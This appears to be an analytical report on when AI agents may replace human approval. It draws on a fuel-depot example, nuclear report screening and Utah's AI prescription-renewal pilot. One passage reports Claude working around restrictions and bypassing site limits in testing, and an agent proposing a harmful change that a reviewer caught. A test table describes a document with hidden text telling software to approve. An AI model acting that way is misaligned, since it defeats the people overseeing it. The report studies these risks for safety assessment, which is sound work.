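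Dykstra holds that a person given a generated summary and an approval button can't provide accountability just by being there. Neely's *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (2026) likewise argues that approvers need context from outside the agent's own account.

Extra information helps only if it would look different when the request is faulty. In the leaking valve example, a copy of the permit or a longer summary would look the same whether or not the valve leaked, but a leak test result would differ. If 90% of leaking valves and 1% of tight ones fail the test, an engineer who goes only by the result refuses 90% of the requests with leaking valves and wrongly refuses 1% of the sound ones. Reading one test result may also take less time than reading the summary.

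The result must also reach the engineer by a route that the agent doesn't control. If the agent chooses which leak test to attach, it may attach last year's or the neighbouring tank's. The engineer's screen should take the result straight from the test records, using the tank number on the equipment label. For an unusual job, the engineer can ring the technician, who may mention something that isn't in any record.

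### When one model proposes and checks

One reason to have another agent do the check is that the approver may be tired or badly informed. TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* presents using another agent as one response to reviewers who approve AI output without reading it. However, this creates the same problem of dependence as having two people work from the same drawing.

Suppose a model that misses 10% of faults prepares the request and a copy of the model checks it. If their mistakes were independent, 1% of the faults would get past both. At the level that Swain and Guttmann call high dependence, the copy misses 55% of the faults that the first model missed, so 5.5% get past both. If the copies have identical instructions and records, close to 10% could get past both, and the check would catch almost nothing.

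Buying the checker from another supplier solves only part of the problem, because a different model will still go wrong if it reads the same out-of-date drawing. Dykstra writes that two models with the same prompts, tools, data sources and organisational incentives provide redundancy but no real separation. A checking agent may also rely too heavily on its tools. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether language models checking software for security weaknesses over-rely on a scanning program's assurances, much as people over-rely on AI advice.

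Each of Dykstra's remedies can remove something that the proposer and the checker share. The checker can use a test that existed before the agent began work and that the agent can't change. The interlock at the depot is such a test, since it releases the key only when someone has locked the valve. The agent that proposes an action should have no control over the approval rules or the log. Another person, or a separately run tool or model, can also try to prove the proposal wrong. For example, a checking agent could search the depot's raw maintenance records for reasons to refuse, without seeing the first agent's summary. Dykstra wants more separation for more serious actions.

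### Screening problem reports at nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have used software to screen condition reports, which are staff reports of problems that a committee normally reviews. The software refers some of them to people. *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (Electric Power Research Institute, 2022) explains how to automate that screening. Nuclearn, which Fox runs, prepared the document, so the benefits it lists (less labour, shorter waits, more consistent decisions and easier analysis of trends) come from an interested party. The document also surveys eight utilities and a national laboratory.

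The software learns from old reports and the decisions people made about them. It can then rate a new report's seriousness, assign it to a group and add codes for tracking trends. EPRI also covers whether a fault counts as a functional failure under the NRC's maintenance rule and whether the plant may have to report the problem, two decisions with regulatory consequences.

For each decision, the plant sets the confidence threshold the software must meet to decide alone. People handle the reports that fall below it. EPRI describes a trade-off between accuracy and automation, because a higher threshold leads to fewer mistakes but sends more reports to the committee.

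Software can have high overall accuracy and still miss a significant share of serious problems. Suppose a plant has 10,000 reports a year, of which 100 describe serious problems. The software decides 7,000 alone and gets 99.8% of them right, which leaves 14 mistakes. If all 14 are serious problems that it rated as minor, the committee would not see 14% of the year's serious problems. Software that rated every report as minor would be 99% accurate but catch no serious problems. A plant therefore needs to know what share of serious reports the software catches, separately from its overall accuracy.

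The comparison is also only as reliable as the committee's past decisions. If the committee underrated slow leaks, software trained on its decisions will underrate them too, and those ratings will pass a test against the old records. A plant can reduce this danger by letting the software raise a report's rating on its own but allowing only a person to lower one.

The accuracy figures reported so far are a poor guide to what current software could do. In 2024 the Idaho researchers tested a small model, which scored about 76% at recognising equipment failures, a task close to the maintenance-rule decision. In 2025 Fox gave no accuracy figures for the software that screens plant changes, and most of the uses ScottMadden counted in 2026 had no figure for their benefit.

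ScottMadden was also still asking in 2026 whether every condition report had to reach the committee, so dropping the committee's review of routine reports was not yet standard practice. A plant that wants to drop that review needs its own accuracy test. It can't safely rely on another plant's figure, because its staff describe faults differently and its committee may set a different threshold for "serious".

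### The dispute over human approval

Critics of human approval argue that people click through requests out of habit. Their best evidence is an Anthropic experiment in which testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an opinion piece from the software vendor Unless, calls the permission prompt a queue that people learn to clear. It recommends setting boundaries in advance and having the system enforce them.

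Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of current agents makes effective oversight difficult, and that long use of AI erodes the skills overseers need. Theirs is a position paper and does not report a trial of approvers. They want to keep oversight, and they want developers to give the needs of the people who supervise agents as much weight as the agents' capability.

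Neely's *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)* (2026) adds that approvals are more useful early on, when reading every output teaches people what the agent does. Later the volume grows and approving becomes routine. Neely suggests sending people fewer requests, keeping a short list of actions that are never approved automatically, and having a different system do a second check.

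Supporters of human approval can cite agents' behavior in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had worked around restrictions during testing and internal use, with minimal real-world impact in the cases found so far. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a human reviewer refused a harmful change an agent had proposed, but AISI's *Incident Report* warned that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

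The Anthropic cases support technical barriers more than human approval. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, which works whether or not anyone is paying attention. The AISI case does support keeping a human reviewer, because the reviewer stopped something that no technical barrier had stopped. But one refusal isn't enough to estimate how often reviewers catch problems, and a reviewer looking at one proposed change is in a different position from a user answering the fiftieth prompt of the day.

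Much of the disagreement therefore arises because the two sides have different approvals in mind. If the depot's staff approve requests out of habit, that is a good reason to stop asking them to confirm every repair estimate, but a poor reason to let an agent decide whether a shut valve isolates a petrol tank, because those requests are few and the engineer can look at a leak test. The critics still have to explain who would notice a harmful action that no rule forbids, and their opponents have to explain how the person approving requests will stay alert through a long run of sound ones.

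The loss of skill is harder to deal with. If an agent handles every routine repair request, the depot's next maintenance supervisor may never learn what an ordinary request looks like, and so may miss an odd one that the agent refers to them. Neely has the same worry about junior advisers at firms that copy Arca. The depot could have its staff decide a few routine requests each month before they see the agent's answer, though this would use up some of the time the agent saves.

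## The evidence needed before an approval is automated

Before the depot's agent takes over the maintenance supervisor's check on requests to disable the high-level trip, the company needs evidence that the agent judges them about as well as the supervisor does, and that its mistakes can't cause an overflow. A depot that disables a trip ten times a year would take decades to gather this evidence, so suppose that the company runs 40 such depots and handles 400 requests a year. (All the company's figures and results here are invented.)

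### Defining a wrong decision

The company first writes down what counts as a wrong decision. A wrong approval lets a faulty request through, such as one for a job the technician could have done with the trip on, or one that allows too little time for the repair. A wrong refusal stops or delays a sound request. The company also needs a reference standard, which is a way to establish the right answer in each case independently of the agent.

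It is harder to check whether a refusal was right than whether an approval was. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. If the monitor allows the movement, later recordings usually show whether that was right. If it brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Analysts then have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and a simulation can give only a plausible answer.

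The depot's log records how long approved repairs took, but it has no durations for refused repairs. The company could ask two maintenance planners from other sites to each judge the refused requests independently, without telling them who or what refused each one.

Past supervisors' decisions are a poor reference standard, even though they are already in the database, because an agent that repeats the supervisors' mistakes will score higher than one that corrects them. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 old requests were faulty, and the supervisors stopped 80 of them and approved everything else. An agent that copied every decision would score 100%, despite approving 20 faulty requests. An agent that stopped all 100 faulty requests and approved the rest would score 99.8%.

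### Measuring the supervisors first

The usual claim that an agent is no worse than the present check means little until someone has measured what share of errors the present check catches. The company can't get this figure from the log of rejections, but it can measure it by putting deliberate faults, called seeded errors, into otherwise ordinary requests.

A request with a seeded error must never lead to real work. The permit software should block it whatever the supervisor decides, and the tester should tell the supervisor it was a test right after the decision. Supervisors should know that the company seeds errors, but not when. The errors should come from past incidents and amended requests where possible, because invented ones may be easier to spot.

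Reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, so a realistic test would seed few of them. But at one seeded error in every 50 requests, it would take 25 years to seed 200. The company will have to seed them more densely, probably in practice sessions where supervisors are more alert than usual. The test will therefore overstate how many errors supervisors normally catch and set the agent a harder target, which is safer than setting the target too low.

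Even with good measurements, "no worse" can be ambiguous. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the example of replacing an alarm system. An alarm system's effect on risk depends on how often it misses a danger or gives a false alarm, how it presents information and how well its operators are trained. They conclude the comparison is fairly easy only if the new system behaves almost exactly like the old one. An agent rarely does, so the company has to compare each kind of error separately.

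### Shadow running

In shadow running, the agent receives each real request when the supervisor does and records a decision that the supervisor doesn't see and nobody acts on. The agent may use only the records that exist at that moment. If the company replays old requests instead, it must remove anything added later, such as a note that the repair overran.

The planners then decide which requests should have been approved. Judging only the requests on which the agent and the supervisor disagreed would save time, but would miss any fault that both had overlooked. Checking a sample of the requests that both approved can also miss faults. If both approved 380 of the year's 400 requests, and the planners check 100 of those 380 at random and find nothing wrong, nine of the other 280 could still be faulty. A sample of this size would miss all nine about 6% of the time.

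Shadow running uses realistic requests but includes few faults. If 1% of requests are faulty, the agent will see about four a year, and perhaps none of the dangerous kinds. The company therefore also tests the agent on seeded errors. It should report the results for each kind of fault, because an agent that stops 190 of 200 seeded errors may have missed all ten requests that named the wrong tank.

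### Showing that the agent is no worse

Suppose the supervisors stop 160 of 200 seeded errors (80%) and the agent stops 164 of a similar 200 (82%). An ordinary significance test would show no clear difference, but 200 cases each are too few to reliably detect an agent that is somewhat worse.

Non-inferiority testing, a method common in drug trials, puts the burden of proof on the newcomer. The company first chooses a margin, the largest loss in catch rate it will accept. The agent passes only if

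agent's catch rate − supervisors' catch rate − 1.645 × standard error > −margin

The standard error measures how much the difference would vary by chance, and the factor of 1.645 gives 95% confidence. Here the standard error is 3.9 percentage points, so the left side is about −4.5 points and the agent passes if the allowed margin is 5 points. If the same percentages came from 100 cases each, the left side would be about −7 points and the agent would fail.

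A smaller test can be enough if the agent and the supervisors judge the same requests, because neither then gets easier cases. Suppose they judge the same 100 seeded errors, and the agent stops 8 that the supervisors miss, while the supervisors stop 6 that the agent misses. The agent is again 2 points ahead, but the left side is now about −4 points, so the agent passes.

The risk owner should set the margin before seeing any results. If the company compares each new version of the agent with the previous one, a 5-point margin could let the catch rate fall from 80% to 60% over four versions, each of which passed. The company should therefore compare every version with the original supervisors' catch rate. It should also set a minimum catch rate, because otherwise an agent could pass by matching supervisors who caught almost nothing.

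Wrong refusals need their own limit, since an agent could stop every faulty request by refusing everything. A single limit on all errors would not distinguish an agent that delayed 20 sound repairs in 1,000 decisions from one that approved 20 faulty ones.

Salako and Muhammad found that combining the two kinds of error can mislead even an analyst who tries to be cautious. In their example, a driving monitor makes one error after a long clean run. If the analyst knows only that it made an error, a finite number of further clean decisions restores 95% confidence in its accuracy. But if the analyst knows which kind of error it was, and can't rule out that an accurate monitor would practically never make that kind, no number of clean decisions is enough, because the error may prove that this monitor isn't accurate. A finite number is enough again if there are grounds to believe that even accurate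 monitors sometimes make each kind of error.

### What a clean record can support

If an agent fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance of no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

| Cases without a failure | Failure rate is below about | Time needed at 400 requests a year |
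|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 7.5 months |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2.5 years |
| 3 million | One in a million | 7,500 years |

A failure raises the number of cases needed. To show a failure rate below 1%, the company needs 299 cases with no failures or 473 with one.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean record would occur at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being good enough.

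For approvals, real requests provide even less evidence than the table suggests. If 1% of requests are faulty, an agent that approves everything is wrong in only 1% of cases, which is below the 1.2% upper limit that 250 clean cases can establish. Such an agent has an 8% chance of making no wrong approvals in those 250 cases. Seeded errors provide much more evidence per case. An agent that stops all of 100 seeded errors has a miss rate below about 3%, so at a 1% fault rate it would wrongly approve less than 0.03% of requests. Showing the same with real requests would take about 10,000 of them without a wrong approval. The seeded-error estimate holds only if the seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

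*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for laboratories in which AI runs experiments, would give a system more autonomy after a period without incidents, typically hundreds of successful operations. Three hundred operations without an incident show that the incident rate is below about 1%, which may be acceptable if an incident means a spoiled sample, but not if it means a fire.

The formula also assumes independent cases. Fifty requests about the same switch, with the same drawing and the same records, may amount to little more than one test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) includes an example in which additional failure-free tests eventually reduce an analyst's confidence, because a very long run without failures may mean that the tests are repeating one another. The company should therefore count how many different tanks, faults and depots the requests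 cover, as well as the number of requests.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by a different argument. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and then sees it run for some time without failing, there is only an even chance that it will run for as long again without failing. Establishing a median of a billion hours to the next failure would therefore take a billion failure-free hours. In their view, better statistical methods can't solve this because there isn't enough evidence.

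In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. That made it more important to ask whether the test equipment, and whatever judges the answers, could be trusted. If a company tests an agent on three million computer-generated requests, the agent's clean record is only as reliable as the program that marked its answers.

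### Evidence from before the test

An engineer who has inspected a simple, well-built device doesn't start with no opinion. Bayesian statistics combines such prior confidence with test results, but it normally requires a complete set of probabilities for every possible failure rate, which few people could justify. Zhao and colleagues use a cautious version that needs much less. If the analyst is confident to degree *θ* that the failure rate is at or below a design goal *ε*, then after *n* cases without a failure, their confidence that it is at or below a limit *p* is at least

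*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

In the worst case consistent with the analyst's beliefs, a good system only just meets the goal and a bad one is only just worse than the limit, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart.

If the limit is one failure in 1,000 and the goal is one in 10,000, an analyst who starts out 90% confident that the goal is met needs about 830 cases without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is within the limit. An analyst who starts out only 10% confident needs about 5,700. The ordinary formula, by comparison, requires about 3,000. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues found that strong prior confidence cut the fatality-free distance needed to show that the cars match human drivers from 275 million miles to 69 million, while weak confidence raised it to 476 million.

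Prior confidence needs its own evidence, which Zhao and colleagues suggest getting from safety subsystems simple enough to verify by conventional methods. The depot's interlock might justify 90% confidence, but a language model's fluent answers wouldn't. Their formula can't support any claim stricter than the original goal, however long the test. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends this cautious approach to the chance that software will run without failure for a further period.

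### Unusual conditions and altered documents

Ordinary requests seldom include the conditions in which an agent is most likely to go wrong, so the company has to create them.

| Test | Example at the depot | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual plant state | Another level device on the same tank is also out of service | Refer the request to the shift supervisor |
| Missing data | The database returns no past repairs of this switch | Refer it, and not treat "no record" as "no problem" |
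| Conflicting data | The request names tank 4, but the false alarms come from tank 6 | Ask the technician |
| Manipulated document | A supplier's manual contains hidden text telling software to approve | Ignore the instruction and report the document |
| Reworded request | The technician submits a refused request again in other words | Refuse it again |

The 3/*n* rule assumes that cases arise at random, so it doesn't apply to manipulation, where someone who wants an approval can keep looking for a wording that works. An agent that resists 300 altered documents may still be fooled by the next one every time it is submitted. The company should record how hard the testers tried and what they knew about the agent, and rely on the permit software to block anything outside the agent's limits.

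An agent that passes difficult tests may still fail on easier cases. If a beam holds more than its normal load, an engineer can infer that it will also hold lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this inference usually doesn't work for software, which fails on particular combinations of events, not simply when conditions become more severe.

Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an exercise in which regulators, plant operators and technologists worked through a mock safety case for AI that detects anomalies in a reactor's live data. They suggested independent checks of the data and tight boundaries to keep the AI within the conditions it was trained for. The depot can apply similar boundaries by having the permit software refer a request to a person if it involves a tank or type of repair that the company hasn't tested the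 software on.

### Staged release and stopping rules

After these tests, the company can let the agent decide at two depots, with the supervisor still reviewing each approval before work starts. It can then drop that review there and extend the arrangement to ten depots, and finally to all 40.

It should fix the rules for stopping before the first stage. One rule might be to return to the previous stage if the agent makes three or more wrong repair estimates in its first 50 decisions. If the agent's true error rate is 10%, the highest rate consistent with the earlier figures, this rule stops it 89% of the time. If the true rate is 2%, the rule stops the agent needlessly about 8% of the time. A single permit issued outside the agent's limits should stop the release at every depot.

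Without fixed rules, a project team can explain away each failure or keep trying until the agent passes. An agent that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of handling 300 cases without a failure. But if the team responds to each failed attempt with small changes that don't improve the agent, then tests it again on new cases, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is about 40%. The final report should therefore list every attempt.

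Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, offer a way to decide how fast to expand automation. They calculate a "confidence horizon" from the initial probability that a system has no dangerous faults and the amount of operation it has completed without an accident. The horizon is how much further the system can operate before the chance of having no accident in that time falls below a chosen level. If that level is 95%, a system with a 92% initial probability of having no dangerous faults may make about five times as many further decisions as it has already made, while one that starts at 50% may make only a fifth as many.

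The horizon is measured in decisions, so a growing company reaches it sooner. If new depots join at a steady rate, a horizon of five times the decisions made so far lasts only about 1.45 times as long as it took to make them. Bishop and colleagues intend this version of the method for systems simple enough that they might contain no dangerous faults. A key interlock could qualify, but few engineers would be confident that a language model will never make a dangerous mistake.

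A model update can make the earlier evidence irrelevant, because the company tested a different agent. Zhao and colleagues calculated the effect for a self-driving car whose first version had completed the 69 million fatality-free miles. An assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse still needs about 19 million more miles, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million, far more than the first version needed. Littlewood and Strigini add that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the system for a long time without failures.

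The company should keep the agent's version fixed and require its supplier to give notice of any change. After an update, or a change to the agent's instructions, tools or data sources, the company should return the agent to shadow running and test it again with seeded errors, including some new ones.

### Resting the safety claim on other systems

An AI agent that is right 94% of the time may be good enough for some purposes, but *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) puts the failure rates required in nuclear process control at around one in a million. A 6% error rate is 60,000 times higher. The comparison is rough, because Bye gives 94% as an example, not a measurement, and a wrong answer doesn't always cause a failure in the plant.

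Bye, who works at a Norwegian energy research institute, still sees a place for AI if the plant confines it. His example is a machine-learning program that controlled the level in a tank at a chemical plant where a conventional controller couldn't be used. Engineers can test such a program for its intended use because its inputs and outputs are limited, and separate safety systems deal with the consequences if it fails. The safety claim can then rest on those systems instead of the AI. But Bye concludes that AI must not act on safety systems or in the live control of a plant without human oversight.

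Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, work out how adding AI changes the safety argument. If a plant already has an independent safety function, its owner must show that the AI and the software monitoring it can't interfere with that function. If the ordinary control system also provides the safety, the owner has more to prove:

1. The monitor notices trouble and hands control back to the old system before the plant becomes unsafe.
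2. The old system can then keep the plant safe.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old system fail.

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) agree that assurance should focus on using AI safely within a system, and they object to the shift towards trying to show that the AI itself is safe.

Confinement can be less complete than it looks. Bye warns that hidden links between maintenance and safety can let a mistake made away from the control room weaken the plant unnoticed. The depot has such a link, because its agent can't open the inlet valve but does decide whether a repair requires disabling the trip. Each time the agent approves a disabling unnecessarily, only the interlock and the engineer's review are left to prevent an overflow. If its approvals raised disablings from 10 to 20 a year, the earlier estimate of one overflow in 1,000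 years would become one in 500, even though the interlock was as reliable as before.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

The international standards for this are unfinished. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report (TR 5469), describes methods and risks. It distinguishes safety functions that use AI from safety functions without AI that guard AI-controlled equipment. The depot's interlock is the second kind.

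A further document, TS 22440, will have three parts. The first sets requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. The others give guidance and examples. BSI, the British standards body, says the project is meant to address AI because existing general standards on functional safety don't fully cover it. According to ISO/IEC records, the examples were still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026, so a company should check which parts are now in force.

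Older rules for software already differ on how much testing can prove. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains that IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends statistical testing but notes that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western civil aviation regulators accept evidence of good development practice instead of a statistical demonstration. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good production and for independent checks that include statistical testing. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that guidelines for the British nuclear industry never allowed safety-critical software to be credited with failing less often than once in 10,000 demands.

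The participants in the OECD exercise on reactor monitoring wanted several different barriers for high-stakes decisions, such as confirming the AI's output with fixed rules or a physical model. They judged that being able to explain an AI system's output isn't enough for uses with serious safety consequences.

### A one-page safety case for one signature

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. After a year of shadow running, the company could write one for automating the maintenance supervisor's signature.

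| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | For repairs of up to six hours on tanks with the key interlock, giving the maintenance supervisor's check to the agent does not noticeably raise the chance of an overflow. The agent's catch rate is no more than 5 points below the supervisors', and it wrongly refuses or refers no more than 10% of sound requests. |
| Argument | The interlock and the process safety engineer's approval prevent an overflow, and neither depends on the agent. The permit software enforces the agent's limits. A wrong estimate within those limits can delay a delivery but can't open the valve. |
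| Evidence | Technicians tried to free the trip key with the valve open on every tank, and failed. The agent stopped 164 of 200 seeded errors and the supervisors stopped 160. In 400 shadow requests, it approved nothing outside its limits (upper bound 0.75%), and it wrongly refused or referred 24 of 396 sound requests (6%, upper bound under 9%). It approved none of 60 requests with missing, conflicting or altered records. |
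| Doubts | The seeded errors may be easier than real ones. The 40 depots keep their records differently. Someone may hold a spare trip key. The agent may approve more disablings than the supervisors did. |
| The company withdraws the claim if | the software issues a permit outside the limits; anyone finds a trip off with its valve unlocked; the hours that trips spend out of service rise by more than a fifth in a year; or the supplier changes the model, its instructions or its data sources without a new test. |

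The row of doubts matters because careful assessments can be badly wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples. Each doubt should lead to some action. The company could search the depots for spare keys in a week, but it may not learn how well the seeded errors matched real ones until the agent has been working for some time.

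The conditions for withdrawal must also stay tied to the original limits. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) uses the example of an aircraft that taxis with the help of machine learning. If the operator later leaves the system on during larger position errors than the design allowed, the safety measure must still count every breach of the original limit. Similarly, if the depot's managers raised the cap on repairs from six hours to eight, they would record fewer breaches without making anything safer. They should keep counting against six hours until the risk owner has approved a new safety case.

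The company couldn't write a similar page for the process safety engineer's approval. The interlock doesn't protect against a shut valve that leaks, so the claim would have to depend on the agent's own judgement. Based on the earlier figures, the agent should make that decision alone only if it is wrong less than once in 2,500 cases. Showing that would take about 7,500 independent cases without a failure, or nearly 19 years of requests from all 40 depots.

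## Cases in medicine and aviation where removing a second check was tested

Researchers and regulators have examined removing a second check in at least four real settings: prescription renewals in Utah, breast screening in Sweden, chest X-rays in Europe and airline cockpits. The quality of the evidence varies widely.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, some Utah residents have been able to ask an AI system made by Doctronic, instead of a licensed prescriber, to renew a prescription. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside state rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, suspends enforcement of certain licensing rules only for these renewals.

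Patients prove their identity and send a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The AI looks for a newer prescription in a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If clinical guidelines allow it, the AI renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it refers the patient to a Doctronic physician. A renewal costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The AI may renew about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but it may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid.

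Every prescription the AI renews in Utah carries a physician's name, but the name alone doesn't show that a physician looked at the case. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a physician approves each renewal either directly or through a protocol that physicians set for the AI. Such a protocol resembles a hospital's standing order, except that software applies the criteria instead of a nurse. The agreement also protects physicians from discipline by the licensing division if they only lent their name to the AI's renewals.

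The agreement gives the AI more authority in three phases.

| Phase | Cases covered | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 patients, later changed to the first 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

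Published accounts disagree about these numbers. In January, *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), a note by the law firm Hooper Lundy, already gave the figure as 250 per drug class, but the signed agreement had 250 patients in total. According to the state's FAQ page, the pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, and the state later changed this so that each group of medicines advances separately, with the office's approval. For phase two, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample, but the agreement requires physicians to review the decisions for all 1,000 patients.

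The change to separate groups was an improvement because, under the original rule, 250 renewals of common blood-pressure tablets could have qualified the AI to renew blood thinners. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but doesn't set a pass mark. The state has been stricter with a newer pilot in which an AI treats acne. Two independent physicians must approve every prescription at first, and they must agree with the AI at least 95% of the time before the pilot can advance.

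### The 97% agreement figure

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot, when a physician still had to authorise every renewal. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in the other 9%. A second physician then reviewed those cases. In 97% of all recommended renewals, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate.

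This procedure can only raise the agreement rate, because the second physician saw only the cases where the first had objected. In 6% of cases, the first physician objected and the second didn't. If the two are equally strict and the second had reviewed every case, there would probably have been about another 6% where the second objected and the first didn't. The agreement rate would then be about 85% if both physicians had to agree with the AI, compared with 91% if only the first physician's judgment counted and 97% if agreement from either was enough.

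Some disagreement is normal. In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, officials reported that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. They also rated the risk in the disputed cases as generally mild.

Physicians considered 31% of the AI's referrals overcautious, or about 9% of all cases. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. The state said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and wasn't rushing to reduce it. A system tuned to refer fewer patients would need new tests, since the 91% applies to the more cautious version.

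Nonalgorithmic relays an October report by the Utah broadcaster KUER that Doctronic received 2,317 renewal requests from January through September, and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. That is about a quarter at most, far below the 72% in the first five months. The two figures may count different things, if many patients gave up or failed the identity check before the AI reached a recommendation. Doctronic reports no adverse events, but even if that is right, fewer than 600 renewals are too few to rule out serious harm in one of every 200.

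### What Utah's reviewers couldn't see

Doctronic's own physicians judged whether each renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered, so their agreement shows little about problems that didn't appear in it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what the pharmacy database may lack, including recent kidney and liver tests, blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital discharge notes. The database may also still show an active prescription for a drug that a specialist stopped last week.

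The office argues that ordinary renewals have the same weakness. A doctor covering for a colleague may work through a queue of requests without looking closely at each patient's tests, and Utah pharmacists are already allowed to give an emergency refill without reaching the prescriber. This is a fair reason not to compare the AI with an ideal doctor. But the office acknowledges that there is little national data on how carefully clinicians review each renewal. The pilot therefore has no measure of how often the approval it is meant to replace catches a problem.

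The memo also concedes that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. It recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full records or have a free video appointment, and record why any decline. The office rejected making this compulsory because it would exclude many patients who have no regular doctor. That may be the right choice for access, but the AI will still renew some prescriptions without the records that would reveal a problem.

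The office relied partly on the drug list to limit this danger. It said in its memo that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memo it proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list, and regular kidney function checks for patients on certain blood thinners. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and the state has since removed it and butalbital, a headache medicine.

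There is little evidence yet about how the pilot has affected patients. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. This is weaker evidence than following patients up, because a patient whose kidneys are slowly failing may not connect the problem with a renewed prescription. An outside team had found ways someone might manipulate the system, though the office thought harm to typical users unlikely. The office also had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Doctors have linked missed medication to around 125,000 US deaths a year, but the pilot hasn't shown how many missed doses it prevents.

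### The medical board's call to suspend the pilot

In a letter dated 20 April 2026 and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the program. The signatories had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without one, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

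The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician still reviewed every renewal. They could also change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. This was a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but a weaker one to the board's main objection, because the pilot is meant to test whether that physician can stop reviewing each renewal in advance. By July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) was reporting that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

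Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that doctors also use an expiring prescription to bring patients in and check on other health problems. Agreement rates don't measure this benefit, so an AI could make every renewal correctly and still cause some patients to miss a cancer test. Doctronic's agreement limits this loss by requiring patients to see a clinician, in person or by video, after a set number of refills.

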